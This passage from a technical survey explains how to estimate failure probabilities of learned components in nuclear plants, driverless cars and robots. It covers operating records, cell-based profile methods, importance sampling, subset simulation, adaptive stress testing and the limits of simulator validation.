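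Whole trials can also depend on each other, for instance if testers run them in similar weather. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Salako and Muhammad warn that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic. They calculated that when an assessor has some doubt about independence, the guaranteed confidence first rises and then falls towards zero as clean trials accumulate. This is because a very long clean record may mean either that the component is good or that easy conditions have lasted a long time. More trials under the same conditions cannot show which explanation is right, but trials under different conditions might.

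The upper limit applies only to the mix of demands that the testers sampled. In the earlier example, severe events made up 0.1 percent of demands. A random sample of 299 demands has a 74 percent chance of containing none of them, so the network could pass the test and still fail on every severe event. The limit of 0.01 on overall $p$ would remain valid, but the testers would need 299 severe transients to show that the network fails on fewer than 1 percent of severe events. If they choose transients by hand or from a regular grid, they need a further argument to apply the limit to plant demands.

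Failures are easy to recognise in the EBR-II simulations because the estimates can be compared with the true fuel temperature. That temperature is not available in the reactor, so a plant could operate for years with wrong estimates and record no failures. If a check catches only half of all failures, the upper limit after a clean record doubles from $3/n$ to $6/n$. A clean record puts no limit on failures of a kind that the check can never catch.

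Interventions cause a related problem. If a safety monitor makes a car brake and no accident follows, that does not show the braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad suggest that analysts use data recorded before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it. The analysts' judgement then depends on a model of how other road users would have behaved, and Salako and Muhammad's calculations do not cover errors in such judgements.

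Test results may not apply after a software update, because the new version may fail on different inputs. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the period between significant updates. Suppose a team retrains a network every month and runs 10,000 clean trials on each version. After ten years it has 1.2 million clean trials, but the limit for the version in service is still 3 × 10⁻⁴ unless the team can argue that earlier results apply to it. The National Academies committee warns that small changes to data, parameters or configuration can have very large effects on a system's behaviour. It also found little guidance in research papers, standards or engineering practice on how to evaluate learned components in operation.

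Discarding all earlier evidence may be too strict. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions with its software unchanged. Based on weather and traffic data, the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The paper estimates that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can then replace about 120 summer ones, and finds that the benefit levels off as winter evidence accumulates. The figure of 120 is uncertain, because the confidence levels reported in the paper imply a larger number. The paper leaves changes to the software itself for future work. To reuse evidence for a retrained network, the assessor would have to justify believing that the new version is no worse, which is hard without new tests because of possible negative flips.

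### Robot success rates

Artificial Analysis tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks in which they controlled a simulated humanoid robot (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, November 2026). The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. If the episodes are independent, the 95 percent interval for its success rate is about 51 to 70 percent.

That interval is probably too narrow for robot tasks in general, because episodes of the same task tend to have similar outcomes. In the extreme case, the task alone determines the outcome, so ten attempts at it provide no more information than one. The effective sample size is then ten, and the interval widens to roughly 32 to 84 percent, which more episodes of the same ten tasks would not narrow.

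An episode can fail because the robot stands still, which may be harmless, or because it falls on someone, so the failure probability of 0.39 is also not an accident probability. For a fault tree, testers would have to count dangerous failures separately. If they saw none in 100 episodes, the upper limit on the probability of a dangerous failure would still be 3 percent per episode.

Reports of robot performance need the number of attempts as well as the percentage. A success rate of 96 percent could mean 24 successes in 25 attempts, which gives an interval of about 80 to 99 percent, or 960 in 1,000, which gives one of about 95 to 97.

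### Records from nuclear plants

US nuclear plants have long supplied failure counts for simple protection equipment. The equipment in the data from 1984 to 1995 was mostly analog. Bistables, which compare a reading with a trip limit, failed 55 times in 102,094 demands, a failure probability of 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ per demand. The mechanical parts of reactor trip breakers failed once in 97,359 demands, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per demand after a standard correction for small counts.

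The NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (NUREG/CR-7313, June 2026) examines whether similar estimates are possible for conventional digital systems. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory searched both the event reports that plants must send to the regulator and a broader database run by the industry.

| | Reports to the regulator, 2016–2023 | Industry database, 1997–2023 |
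|---|---|---|
| Records searched | 1,580 | 2,104 with a digital, cyber or instrumentation cause |
| Digital events found | 43 | 636 potential events |
| Hardware-related | 23 | 489 |
| Software-related | 20 | 178 (31 events count as both) |
| Cause unknown | Not given | 88.5% of hardware events, 61.2% of software events |

Digital failures caused 19 of about 340 unexpected reactor trips between 2016 and 2023.

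Trends in the two databases are hard to interpret. The digital share of reports to the regulator rose from 1.4 percent in 2016 to 5.6 percent in 2023, but mainly because the total number of reports fell from 364 to 144. The number of digital events rose only from five to eight, which could easily be chance. The industry database lists just two digital events for 2023, its lowest annual count, although it is supposed to cover less serious events as well. It probably missed some events or classified them differently.

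Neither database consistently records how often digital components worked, so neither can routinely be used to calculate failure probabilities. The industry database has demands and running hours for equipment such as pumps, valves and generators, but not for software. Analysts could use the figures for the hardware that the software controls, but the NRC report warns that this would give an incomplete picture because digital components that never failed would be missing. Liu and colleagues conclude that the data are good enough for identifying failure modes and affected systems, but not yet for routine reliability estimates.

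In aviation, incident rates can be estimated because total flight hours are roughly known. The NRC report cites a study that found 67 computer-related incidents in about 336 million hours of commercial flight, or 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Reporting was voluntary, so the true rate is probably higher.

The nuclear data are even less informative about learned components. The software causes listed in reports to the regulator are design and modelling errors, incorrect logic settings, configuration errors and inadequate procedures. None of these categories separates a gap in training data from an ordinary design error, so an analyst could not identify failures of trained models in the records even if there were any.

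### Records from driverless cars

Driverless fleets have a much better denominator for crash rates, because their operators log every mile. US operators must also report crashes to NHTSA. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) used these records to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same areas. The Waymo data run to January 2025 and cover only miles without a human driver. The study appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, but Waymo employs its authors and supplied the mileage.

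Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury or worse. The rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96 percent lower, with an interval of 87 to 99 percent. The fleet had therefore driven enough miles for a statistical comparison of all three outcomes.

Comparing death rates takes more driving, because only about 1.2 people die per 100 million vehicle miles on US roads. To show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is lower, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death. After 56.7 million miles without a death, the upper confidence limit would still be 5.3 deaths per 100 million miles, more than four times the national average. Waymo's fleet has driven much further since then, so mileage is becoming less of an obstacle. But a single death would raise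 the required distance to about 400 million miles, and a comparison limited to the fleet's own cities and road types would need a different benchmark.

The miles also come from many software versions, so the total is good evidence about the service's average safety over the period but weaker evidence about the latest release. Crash rates can also miss specific failures. For example, the violations that led to Waymo's school-bus recall caused no reported collisions.

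An analyst also cannot infer a learned component's failure probability from a crash rate. If a perception network misses a pedestrian and a separate braking system stops the car, the network's error does not appear in the crash record. To use driving experience, a nuclear engineer would need to know how many times the network was wrong and how many times something else prevented the harm.

### A failure database for learned components

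The NRC report proposes that a database of digital failures should record each event's date, plant, failed component, affected equipment, failure mode and cause. Liu and colleagues would add the operating mode, how the failure was detected, the evidence for its classification, the number of components in service, and their demands or operating hours. For a learned component, Salako and Muhammad propose a log that would supply most of the information these fields leave out. It would record each decision with the software version, the inputs, the operating conditions and a later verdict on whether the decision was right.

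The table combines these proposals with several fields specific to learned components.

| Field | What an analyst can do with it |
|---|---|
| Number of demands or operating hours, including those without failures | Calculate a probability or rate |
| Model version, training-data version and configuration | Start a separate count after each change |
| Function served, equipment affected and backups available | Match the failure to a basic event in a fault tree |
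| Operating conditions and similarity of the input to the training data | Separate mild demands from severe or unfamiliar ones |
| Inputs and recent history | Replay the demand on a later version |
| Output, correct answer and how someone established it | Check the verdict and estimate how many failures go unnoticed |
| Class of unsafe control action and size of the error | Count dangerous failures separately |
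| Runtime monitor's verdict and the plant's response | Estimate how often other safeguards catch an error |
| Cause, evidence for it and any simultaneous failures | Estimate common cause failures |

The number of demands is the most important field in an operating record. Four recorded failures could mean a failure probability of 0.04 if there were 100 demands, or 0.000004 if there were a million. Demands must also be counted separately for each version and set of conditions, because a fleet-wide total would mix components with different values of $p$.

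A log that records the type of each failure can support a tighter estimate than one that records only the total. In an example log by Salako and Muhammad, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. The 95 percent upper limit on the rate of missed dangers is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per decision. If the log gave only the total of four failures, the analyst would have to allow for all four being missed dangers, and the limit would rise to 1.8 × 10⁻⁴.

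Storing the full inputs of every demand may be impractical for a component that makes ten decisions per second. A database could keep complete counts, the inputs of every known failure, and the inputs of one randomly chosen success in a thousand. Analysts could use the sampled successes to estimate $P(x)$, which describes how often each operating condition occurs. Reviewers could also check them for failures wrongly recorded as successes.

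Even a complete database would grow slowly for a function that plants rarely need. Twenty plants, each with one loss of flow every ten years, would supply two demands per year. Routine operation and minor disturbances would provide many more comparisons between the network's estimates and other evidence of the plant's state. The database should keep these comparisons separate from real demands, because a network that is accurate in normal operation may still be wrong in an accident.

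## Estimates from the operational profile and simulation

If a plant needs a function only once in ten years, engineers cannot wait for real demands to measure how often it fails. They can instead work out the two factors in $p = \sum P(x)\,f(x)$ separately, where $P(x)$ is how often each input occurs and $f(x)$ is whether the component fails on it. They can divide the possible inputs into small cells, test each cell and add up the results, or they can draw inputs at random in a simulator, deliberately favouring those that cause failures.

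### Dividing the inputs into cells

*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) develops the cell method for classifiers, which are networks that assign each input to a category, such as a red or a green signal. The method relies on a minimum distance between inputs with different correct labels, which researchers have found in the image collections they examined. If the cells are small compared with that distance, all inputs in a cell have the same correct label, so a tester who knows the label of one can check the network on thousands of others in the cell without labelling them.

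The failure probability becomes a sum over cells:

$$p = \sum_i P_i\,\lambda_i$$

Here $P_i$ is the chance that the next demand falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the share of that cell where the network is wrong. The calculation takes four steps.

1. Find the smallest distance between examples with different labels, and choose a cell size below it.
2. Estimate each $P_i$ from a record of inputs in use. Zhao and colleagues use kernel density estimation, which replaces every recorded input with a small smooth bump and adds the bumps together. A cell close to many recorded inputs thus gets a high probability even if none of them fell inside it.
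3. Give each cell a label, run the network on random inputs from the cell and count the errors. A cell that contains examples with conflicting labels counts as wrong everywhere. A cell without any examples takes the label that the network itself gives most often there.
4. Multiply, add up, and combine the uncertainties of all the estimates.

Suppose that a network's inputs fall into just three cells, and testers try 10,000 random inputs in each.

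| Cell | Chance of a demand, $P_i$ | Errors in 10,000 tests | Error share, $\lambda_i$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 2 | 0.0002 | 0.00019 |
| B | 0.049 | 50 | 0.005 | 0.000245 |
| C | 0.001 | 4,000 | 0.4 | 0.0004 |
| Total | 1 | | | 0.000835 |

Cell C receives one demand in a thousand but accounts for almost half of the failure probability. A plain average of the three error shares would be 0.135, about 160 times too high, because it weights the cells equally.

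The analyst can use the uncertainty calculation to decide where more work would help. A standard error of 0.0005 in cell C's share of demands would add 0.0002 to the uncertainty of the total. The sampling error of the tests in cell C adds only 0.000005, so testing that cell further would barely reduce the total uncertainty. Testing cell A further would help, because its error rate is based on only two errors and nearly all demands fall in that cell.

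### What the experiments found

Zhao and colleagues tried the method on three sets of points in a square and on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object). The first set of points came from a public challenge by Siemens Mobility, where the points could represent traffic lights. In that set, the smallest distance between points with different labels was about 0.004 of the square's side, so the square was divided into 250 × 250 cells.

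| Data | Error on test set | Average over cells, all weighted equally | Estimated $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 |
| Sparse artificial points | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 |
| Dense artificial points | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 |
| MNIST | 0.0235 | 0.107 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0853 | 0.238 | 0.234 |

For the Siemens points, the estimate is higher than the equal-weight average because the network errs most near the boundary between the two categories, where demands are also most common. The profile is meant to capture this effect.

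If, as Zhao and colleagues assume, their data are a fair sample of real use, the ordinary test error is already an unbiased estimate of $p$, and the two columns should agree apart from chance. For the sparse points they differ by a factor of ten. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low cell averages to the networks' robustness, but the treatment of empty cells is another likely reason. An empty cell is labelled by a majority vote of the network's own predictions, so if the network is wrong throughout the cell, the label is wrong too and no errors are counted. With dense data there are fewer empty cells, and the two columns are much closer.

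For the images, the estimates are higher than the test errors. The tests within each cell include small random changes to the pixels, which often mislead networks of this kind. Zhao and colleagues assume that inputs are spread evenly within a cell, but a real camera may not produce such changes as often as that assumption implies.

The published confidence limits are also too tight. For the Siemens points, the 97.5 percent upper limit is 0.004899, barely above the estimate of 0.004891. The published limit matches the estimate plus 1.96 times the variance, but the stated formula uses the square root of the variance, which gives about 0.0088. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) extended the method in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* and printed the same limits.

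### When there are too many cells

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Dividing each measurement into 250 intervals gives 62,500 cells for the two inputs of the EBR-II temperature network, but would give about 4 × 10³³ for the fourteen measurements that the researchers started with. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels would need far more cells, because it has 196,608 values.

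For images, both teams first train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a few numbers and can approximately rebuild the image from them. They estimate the operational profile in this compressed space, which has 8 dimensions for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and then test the classifier on small changes to full-sized images. Even the compressed space has too many cells to test them all, so Zhao and colleagues tested only the most probable ones. They tested 170,000 cells for MNIST, at 0.43 seconds each, and 23,000 for CIFAR-10, at 6.74 seconds each. Run one after another, these tests would take about 20 hours for MNIST and 43 hours for CIFAR-10.

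The cautious way to treat untested cells is to assume that they fail every time. If the tested cells cover 99 percent of demands, the estimate then cannot fall below 0.01, however good the network is. Dong and colleagues instead test a random sample of neighbourhoods and take an average weighted by the profile. This removes the lower limit, but every neighbourhood in their sample surrounds an image already collected, so situations missing from the collection contribute nothing to the estimate.

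Dong and colleagues used this version on the object detector of a simulated underwater vehicle and on a small wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs. For the robot, they compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the network also learns from images altered to mislead it. Adversarial training usually made their networks more robust, but here it cut the detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they found that a loss this large can reduce overall reliability. Such comparisons are a realistic use of the method because many of its errors affect both networks in the same way.

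### How far this answers the regulators

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC wrote in 2024 that no method exists to quantify an AI component's failure probability, although the cell method was then three years old. However, Zhao and colleagues end their paper on the method by listing unsolved problems, including how to learn the profile when there are many inputs, how to label an empty cell correctly, and how inputs are distributed within a cell. Their experiments also did not compare any estimate with failures counted in service.

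The EBR-II network avoids some of these problems. A simulator can calculate the correct fuel temperature anywhere, so there are no unlabelled cells. The network's output is a number rather than a category, so testers would apply the 10 °C criterion. However, because the second pump may respond late, flow and plenum temperature do not always determine the fuel temperature, and no cell in these two inputs, however small, has a single correct answer. The analyst would have to add the speeds of both pumps as further dimensions. With 50 intervals each, four inputs give 6.25 million cells, which is feasible for a network this small. The regulators' statement is therefore too pessimistic for such a component, provided that someone can defend the profile and the simulator, but it is still close to the truth for a network that reads camera images.

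### Where the profile comes from

In the three-cell example, the estimate depends heavily on the rarest cell.

| Assumed share of cell C | Estimated $p$ |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| 0.001 | 0.0008 |
| 0.01 | 0.0044 |

The network and its test results are the same in all three rows. A similar effect appears in language models. According to *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on one reading test and 55.2 percent on another. If nine in ten of a user's questions resembled the first test and the rest resembled the second, about 13 percent of the answers would be wrong. With the opposite mix, about 41 percent would be wrong.

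The obvious source for the shares is a log of past demands, but a short log says little about rare ones. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) offers a way to express this. Its authors sort demands into groups of similar difficulty and count how many fall into each. Because a full prior distribution is hard to justify when the log is short, they fix only its total weight $s$ and let it favour any group. If $m$ of $M$ logged demands fall in a group, its estimated share lies between

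$$\frac{m}{M+s} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{m+s}{M+s}$$

With $s = 2$ and a log of 200 demands, none of them in cell C, the share of demands in cell C could be anywhere from 0 to 0.0099, which puts the failure probability between 0.0004 and 0.0044. If twenty plants together produced two demands per year, collecting 200 would take a century, so a single plant's records would contain too few demands to establish the profile of a rare accident.

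Analysts can get a better profile by building it from its parts. An analyst can use the pump records in the nuclear industry's database to estimate how often a pump slows down and by how much, add failure rates for the sensors, and run a plant simulator to calculate which flows and temperatures the network would receive. This profile draws on far more data than a log of accidents would provide, but it omits any initiating event the analyst did not think of.

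### Importance sampling

A simulator can also estimate $p$ without dividing the inputs into cells. In plain Monte Carlo sampling, it draws demands from the profile and counts the failures. The relative standard error after $n$ draws is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, so an estimate accurate to 10 percent takes about $100/p$ runs, or 100 million for a failure probability of 10⁻⁶.

Importance sampling reduces this number by simulating dangerous inputs more often than they occur and correcting for the excess. Let $Q(x)$ be the probability with which the simulator draws input $x$. Multiplying and dividing by $Q(x)$ leaves the sum unchanged:

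$$p = \sum_x P(x)\,f(x) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,f(x)$$

The right-hand side is the average of $\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} f(x)$ over inputs drawn from $Q$. The analyst therefore draws inputs from $Q$, weights each failure by $P(x)/Q(x)$, adds up the weights and divides by the number of draws. The result is correct on average for any $Q$ that gives some probability to every input on which the component can fail.

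In the earlier mix of loss-of-flow events, the network fails on one in a thousand moderate events and half of the severe ones, and the true $p$ is about 0.0006. An analyst simulates 10,000 events, half of them severe.

| Event | Share in plant | Share in simulation | Weight | Expected failures | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 0.099 | 0.4 | 0.2475 | 4 | 0.99 |
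| Severe | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 2,500 | 5 |

The weighted total is 5.99, and dividing it by 10,000 gives an estimated failure probability of 0.000599 per event. The standard error is about 8 percent of the estimate. Plain sampling with 10,000 events would produce about six failures and a standard error of 41 percent. It would need 24 times as many runs to reach the same 8 percent.

Because mild events carry a large weight, if the network failed on just one simulated mild event, the failure would add 0.0009 to the estimate and more than double it. Importance sampling works badly when failures occur in conditions that the analyst did not expect and the simulator rarely samples.

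The best possible $Q$ would draw only failures, in proportion to how often they occur, but an analyst who knew that distribution would already know $p$. Practical methods approach it gradually. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) fits a quick-to-evaluate statistical model to the first simulation results and uses it to choose the next inputs. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) addresses controllers that make a long series of decisions. Its sampler picks each new disturbance according to the state the system has reached. On four test systems, it gave more accurate estimates than plain sampling and earlier forms of importance sampling.

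### Approaching failure in stages

Subset simulation is another way to estimate the probability of rare failures, using a series of less rare events. The analyst scores each run by how close it came to failure, for example by its highest fuel temperature. The analyst then keeps the hottest tenth of the runs, varies them slightly, keeps the hottest tenth of the results, and repeats this until the runs reach the failure limit. A failure with a probability $p$ of 10⁻⁶ takes six stages, each with a conditional probability of 0.1. *SCARCE* (2026) explains that the number of runs needed grows with the logarithm of $1/p$, whereas for plain sampling it grows with $1/p$. If the runs within each stage were independent, about 32,000 runs would give the 10 percent accuracy for which plain sampling needs 100 million. The true number is higher because runs after the first stage are variations of earlier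 ones and so are not independent.

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaced the sharp limits between stages with gradual ones. Let $s(x)$ be a safety score, with failure at or below a threshold $\gamma$. Stage $k$ samples inputs in proportion to

$$P(x)\; e^{-\beta_k \max(0,\; s(x)-\gamma)}$$

A failing input keeps its full probability, and any other input loses more probability the further it is from failing. In one test case, a rocket has to land on a pad with a radius of 15 metres. When $\beta$ is 0.5 per metre, a landing 2 metres inside the edge keeps 37 percent of its probability and one 10 metres inside keeps 0.7 percent. In the first stage $\beta$ is zero, which gives the ordinary profile. As $\beta$ rises, the samples move towards failure.

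1. Choose the next $\beta$ from the current scores, so that the new stage still overlaps with the old one.
2. Copy the samples that are closer to failure and drop some of the others.
3. Move every sample by a series of small steps that follow both the profile and the slope of the safety score. This spreads out the copies and pushes them towards failure.
4. Train a normalizing flow, a neural network that stretches and bends the samples until they resemble a standard bell curve. Because the flow gives neighbouring stages nearly the same shape, they become easier to compare.
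5. Estimate the ratio between the total probability left in the new stage and in the old one. This uses samples from both stages and a "bridge" distribution halfway between them.

The rounds stop when a preset share of the samples are failures. The estimate of $p$ is the product of all the ratios and that final share. For example, four ratios of 0.1 and a final share of 0.4 give 4 × 10⁻⁵.

In theory, the number of simulator runs needed to reach a given accuracy grows with the square of $\log p$, where $p$ is the failure probability. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, this suggests that the method needs several hundred times fewer runs than plain sampling, up to a constant that the theory doesn't specify. Sinha and colleagues compared the two methods by giving each the same number of simulator runs, between about 50,000 and 100,000, and repeating each experiment ten times.

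| Test system | True $p$ | Squared relative error, plain sampling | Squared relative error, neural bridge sampling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial function | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.18 | 0.005 | 232 |
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.10 | 0.010 | 108 |
| Rocket 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.087 | 0.008 | 11 |
| Racing network 1 | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.09 | 0.23 | 4.8 |
| Racing network 2 | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.95 | 0.12 | 7.8 |
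| Mountain car network | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.24 | 0.095 | 2.6 |

The ratio is roughly how many times more runs plain sampling would need. It is smallest for the three systems with learned controllers. In the mountain car task, where a network drives a weak car up a hill, the inputs that cause failure form a thin, twisted region, and two simpler staged methods did worse there than plain sampling. The racing simulator does not supply the slope of the safety score, so the researchers had to approximate it. A gain of three to eight times is useful, but it is not enough to make estimating failure probabilities of 10⁻⁹ practical.

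The accuracy is still good enough for many fault trees. A squared relative error of 0.23 corresponds to an error of about 48 percent, and the difference between 10⁻⁵ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ seldom changes a licensing decision. The true values for the racing networks are also uncertain, because two million plain runs at these probabilities produce only about 50 and 19 failures.

The two racing networks had almost the same average score, 903 and 899, but the one with the higher average was two to three times as likely to have a disastrous race. The mountain car network had been formally proved to succeed from any starting position in a given range, if the car started at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting speed, which the proof did not cover, and the network then failed about 16 times in a million.

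### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way for a system to fail. A learning program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as the movements of another aircraft. It earns a higher reward for causing a failure and loses reward for using improbable disturbances. Over many trials, it learns to find failures that could plausibly happen.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) used the technique on prototypes of ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to warn pilots of an impending collision. The testers looked for the most likely near collisions between two or three aircraft and reported them to the developers. They also compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was to replace. A similar comparison could help engineers find negative flips after retraining. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in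 Flight Management Systems* (2020), Moss, Lee and colleagues searched for inconsistencies in the flight paths that a commercial system under development predicted. Their search found more failures, and more likely ones, than the methods they compared it with.

The most likely failure can still account for a tiny part of the total failure probability. Suppose one sequence of disturbances that causes a failure has a probability of 10⁻⁸, and 50,000 other failing sequences have a probability of 10⁻⁹ each. The total failure probability is then about 5 × 10⁻⁵, so an analyst who entered 10⁻⁸ in a fault tree would underestimate it by a factor of about 5,000. A search that finds no failures also doesn't prove that failures are rare. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review, points out that stress testing and failure-probability estimation can't guarantee performance, because neither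 covers every scenario. For a quantitative estimate, the search is most useful as a first step, because the failures it finds show where to concentrate samples in importance sampling.

### A missed region behind a narrow interval

Samplers that learn where failures occur can concentrate on one failure region and miss another. Suppose the EBR-II network fails in two separate situations. Severe pump losses that make it fail have a probability of 10⁻⁵ per demand, and a certain combination of sensor drift and moderate pump loss has a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁵, so the true $p$ is 5 × 10⁻⁵. The sampler has found only the first situation and takes 10,000 draws, half from that situation and half from the ordinary profile.

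The ordinary draws have an 82 percent chance of containing no failure from sensor drift. In that case the sampler estimates the failure probability at 10⁻⁵, with a 95 percent interval of 0.98 to 1.02 × 10⁻⁵, although the true value is five times as high. The interval is narrow because it reflects only the variation among the sampled failures. If one drift failure appears, it has a weight of 2, and the estimate jumps to 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, about four times the true value.

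An upper limit on the failure probability must allow for failures outside the known region. The 5,000 ordinary draws contained none, so the zero-failure bound limits their probability to 6 × 10⁻⁴, which is 60 times the reported estimate. Including some ordinary draws in the mixture is still worthwhile because it keeps every weight at or below 2 and makes such a limit possible. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a mixture of this type to derive its high-confidence bounds.

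Samplers have missed failure regions in practice. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trained a diffusion model, a type of network used in many image generators, to produce sensor errors that make a simulated car crash at an intersection. Up to 21 percent of its samples caused a crash, and the samples covered about 80 percent of the kinds of failure that plain sampling had found. The 21 percent measures the sampler's efficiency, not how often the car would crash in use. When the other car came from the west, an older technique, the cross-entropy method, missed two regions prominent among the true failures.

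*Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) reports that crashes with cars from the north were so much more frequent than other crashes that they dominated the training data, and the model missed the other directions. The researchers solved this by training a separate model for each direction. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, describe the same weakness in subset simulation, where samples can become trapped near one failure region. They choose their stages so that samples survive in several directions.

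Separate searches are easy to arrange for a reactor because the hazard analysis already lists initiating events and sensor faults. An analyst can run one search for each and add up the results, weighted by how often each event or fault occurs. This would have found the sensor drift in the example, but it doesn't protect against failure regions that nobody put on the list.

### From the simulator to the road or the plant

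In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) used importance sampling to test Autoware.Universe, a complete open-source driving system, in simulated city traffic. The other vehicles behaved like recorded human drivers but made dangerous manoeuvres more often, and the calculation corrected for this difference. They estimated a crash rate of 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or one crash every 332 miles, which is about a thousand times the rate they give for human drivers. They also found a previously unknown fault that made the car stop unexpectedly in certain roundabouts, and the developers then fixed it.

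This is one of the fullest demonstrations so far, but crashes were not rare in it. Plain simulation would have produced a hundred crashes in about 33,000 miles. For a car as safe as a human driver, the same number would take 33 million miles, and importance sampling has not yet been shown to work on a complete system that safe.

Estimating a rate of this kind also requires traffic situations to occur in realistic proportions. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes the simulator, notes that a list of predefined test scenarios cannot yield a crash rate because it does not include how often each scenario occurs. In their second test, Liu, Yan and colleagues put Autoware through 14 standard situations, such as another car cutting in, and deliberately tested more of the risky cases. The result is a number of situations passed (six according to their abstract, eight according to their introduction),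 which no one could convert into crashes per mile without knowing how often each situation arises.

Even with the right profile, a simulator can be wrong about whether a given demand ends in failure. If $f_{\text{sim}}$ is the simulated outcome and $f$ the real one, the two failure probabilities can differ by at most the chance that the outcomes disagree:

$$|p - p_{\text{sim}}| \;\le\; \sum_x P(x)\,|f(x) - f_{\text{sim}}(x)|$$

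Suppose the simulated failure probability is 10⁻⁵, but the simulator leaves out a delay in the plenum thermometer that makes the real network fail on an additional one in 10,000 demands. The simulator still predicts the outcome correctly on 99.99 percent of demands, but the real failure probability is 11 times the simulated one. To show by comparing outcomes alone that the simulator is wrong on fewer than one demand in 100,000, engineers would need about 300,000 real demands with no disagreement, as many as they would need to test the network directly.

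Checking a simulation against measurements takes much less data than checking it against outcomes. If the simulated plenum temperature lags 3 seconds behind the measured one in ordinary transients, engineers can see this in a handful of recordings and correct the model, even if none of the recordings includes a failure. They still have to argue that the corrected model holds in severe transients, for which there may be no recordings. For a reactor, they can draw on the physics of heat and flow. No comparable laws describe how people behave in traffic, which makes crashes harder to simulate realistically. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) criticises existing simulations for drivers who stay aggressive throughout, make no emergency response or move in physically implausible ways.

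Some developers adjust the simulator until its failures match real statistics. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) acknowledges that even realistic simulated traffic can have the wrong crash frequency, because the driving data behind it contain so few crashes. The paper gives each simulated driver a small probability of various human errors, then tunes these probabilities until each type of crash is about as frequent in the simulation as in real crash records. Because the simulator is tuned to match the records, its agreement with them is not independent evidence. The agreement also concerns crashes between human drivers, and a simulator could reproduce those and still misrepresent how an automated car's cameras perform in low sun.

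The published accuracy figures do not fill this gap. Sinha and colleagues and the diffusion study checked their samplers against plain sampling in the same simulator, which tests the sampling but not the simulator's own errors. Liu, Yan and colleagues tested real cars on a track, including a Tesla that passed both situations they tried, but they describe this as a demonstration of feasibility, and it was too small to yield a crash rate. Salako and Muhammad note that methods for speeding up rare events typically depend on validated simulation models, detailed failure data or fully specified prior beliefs.

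Comparing the simulator directly with a real car would be practical for an immature system. At the rate estimated for Autoware, a real car surrounded by computer-generated traffic would have about ten virtual crashes in 3,300 miles. Ten crashes are enough to estimate the rate to within a factor of about two, which would reveal a large error in the simulator's model of the car, but not in its model of other drivers. The same comparison for a car as safe as a human driver would take more than three million miles. Simulators are therefore easiest to validate for systems that fail often, and a licensing body would have to judge how far that evidence applies to systems that rarely fail.

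## Predicting when a learned component will be wrong

An operator who knows that a network fails on one transient in a hundred still does not know whether the current fuel temperature reading is wrong. To find out, engineers need a score they can calculate for each prediction without knowing the correct answer. Many such scores come from out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs unlike the training data because networks tend to be less accurate on them.

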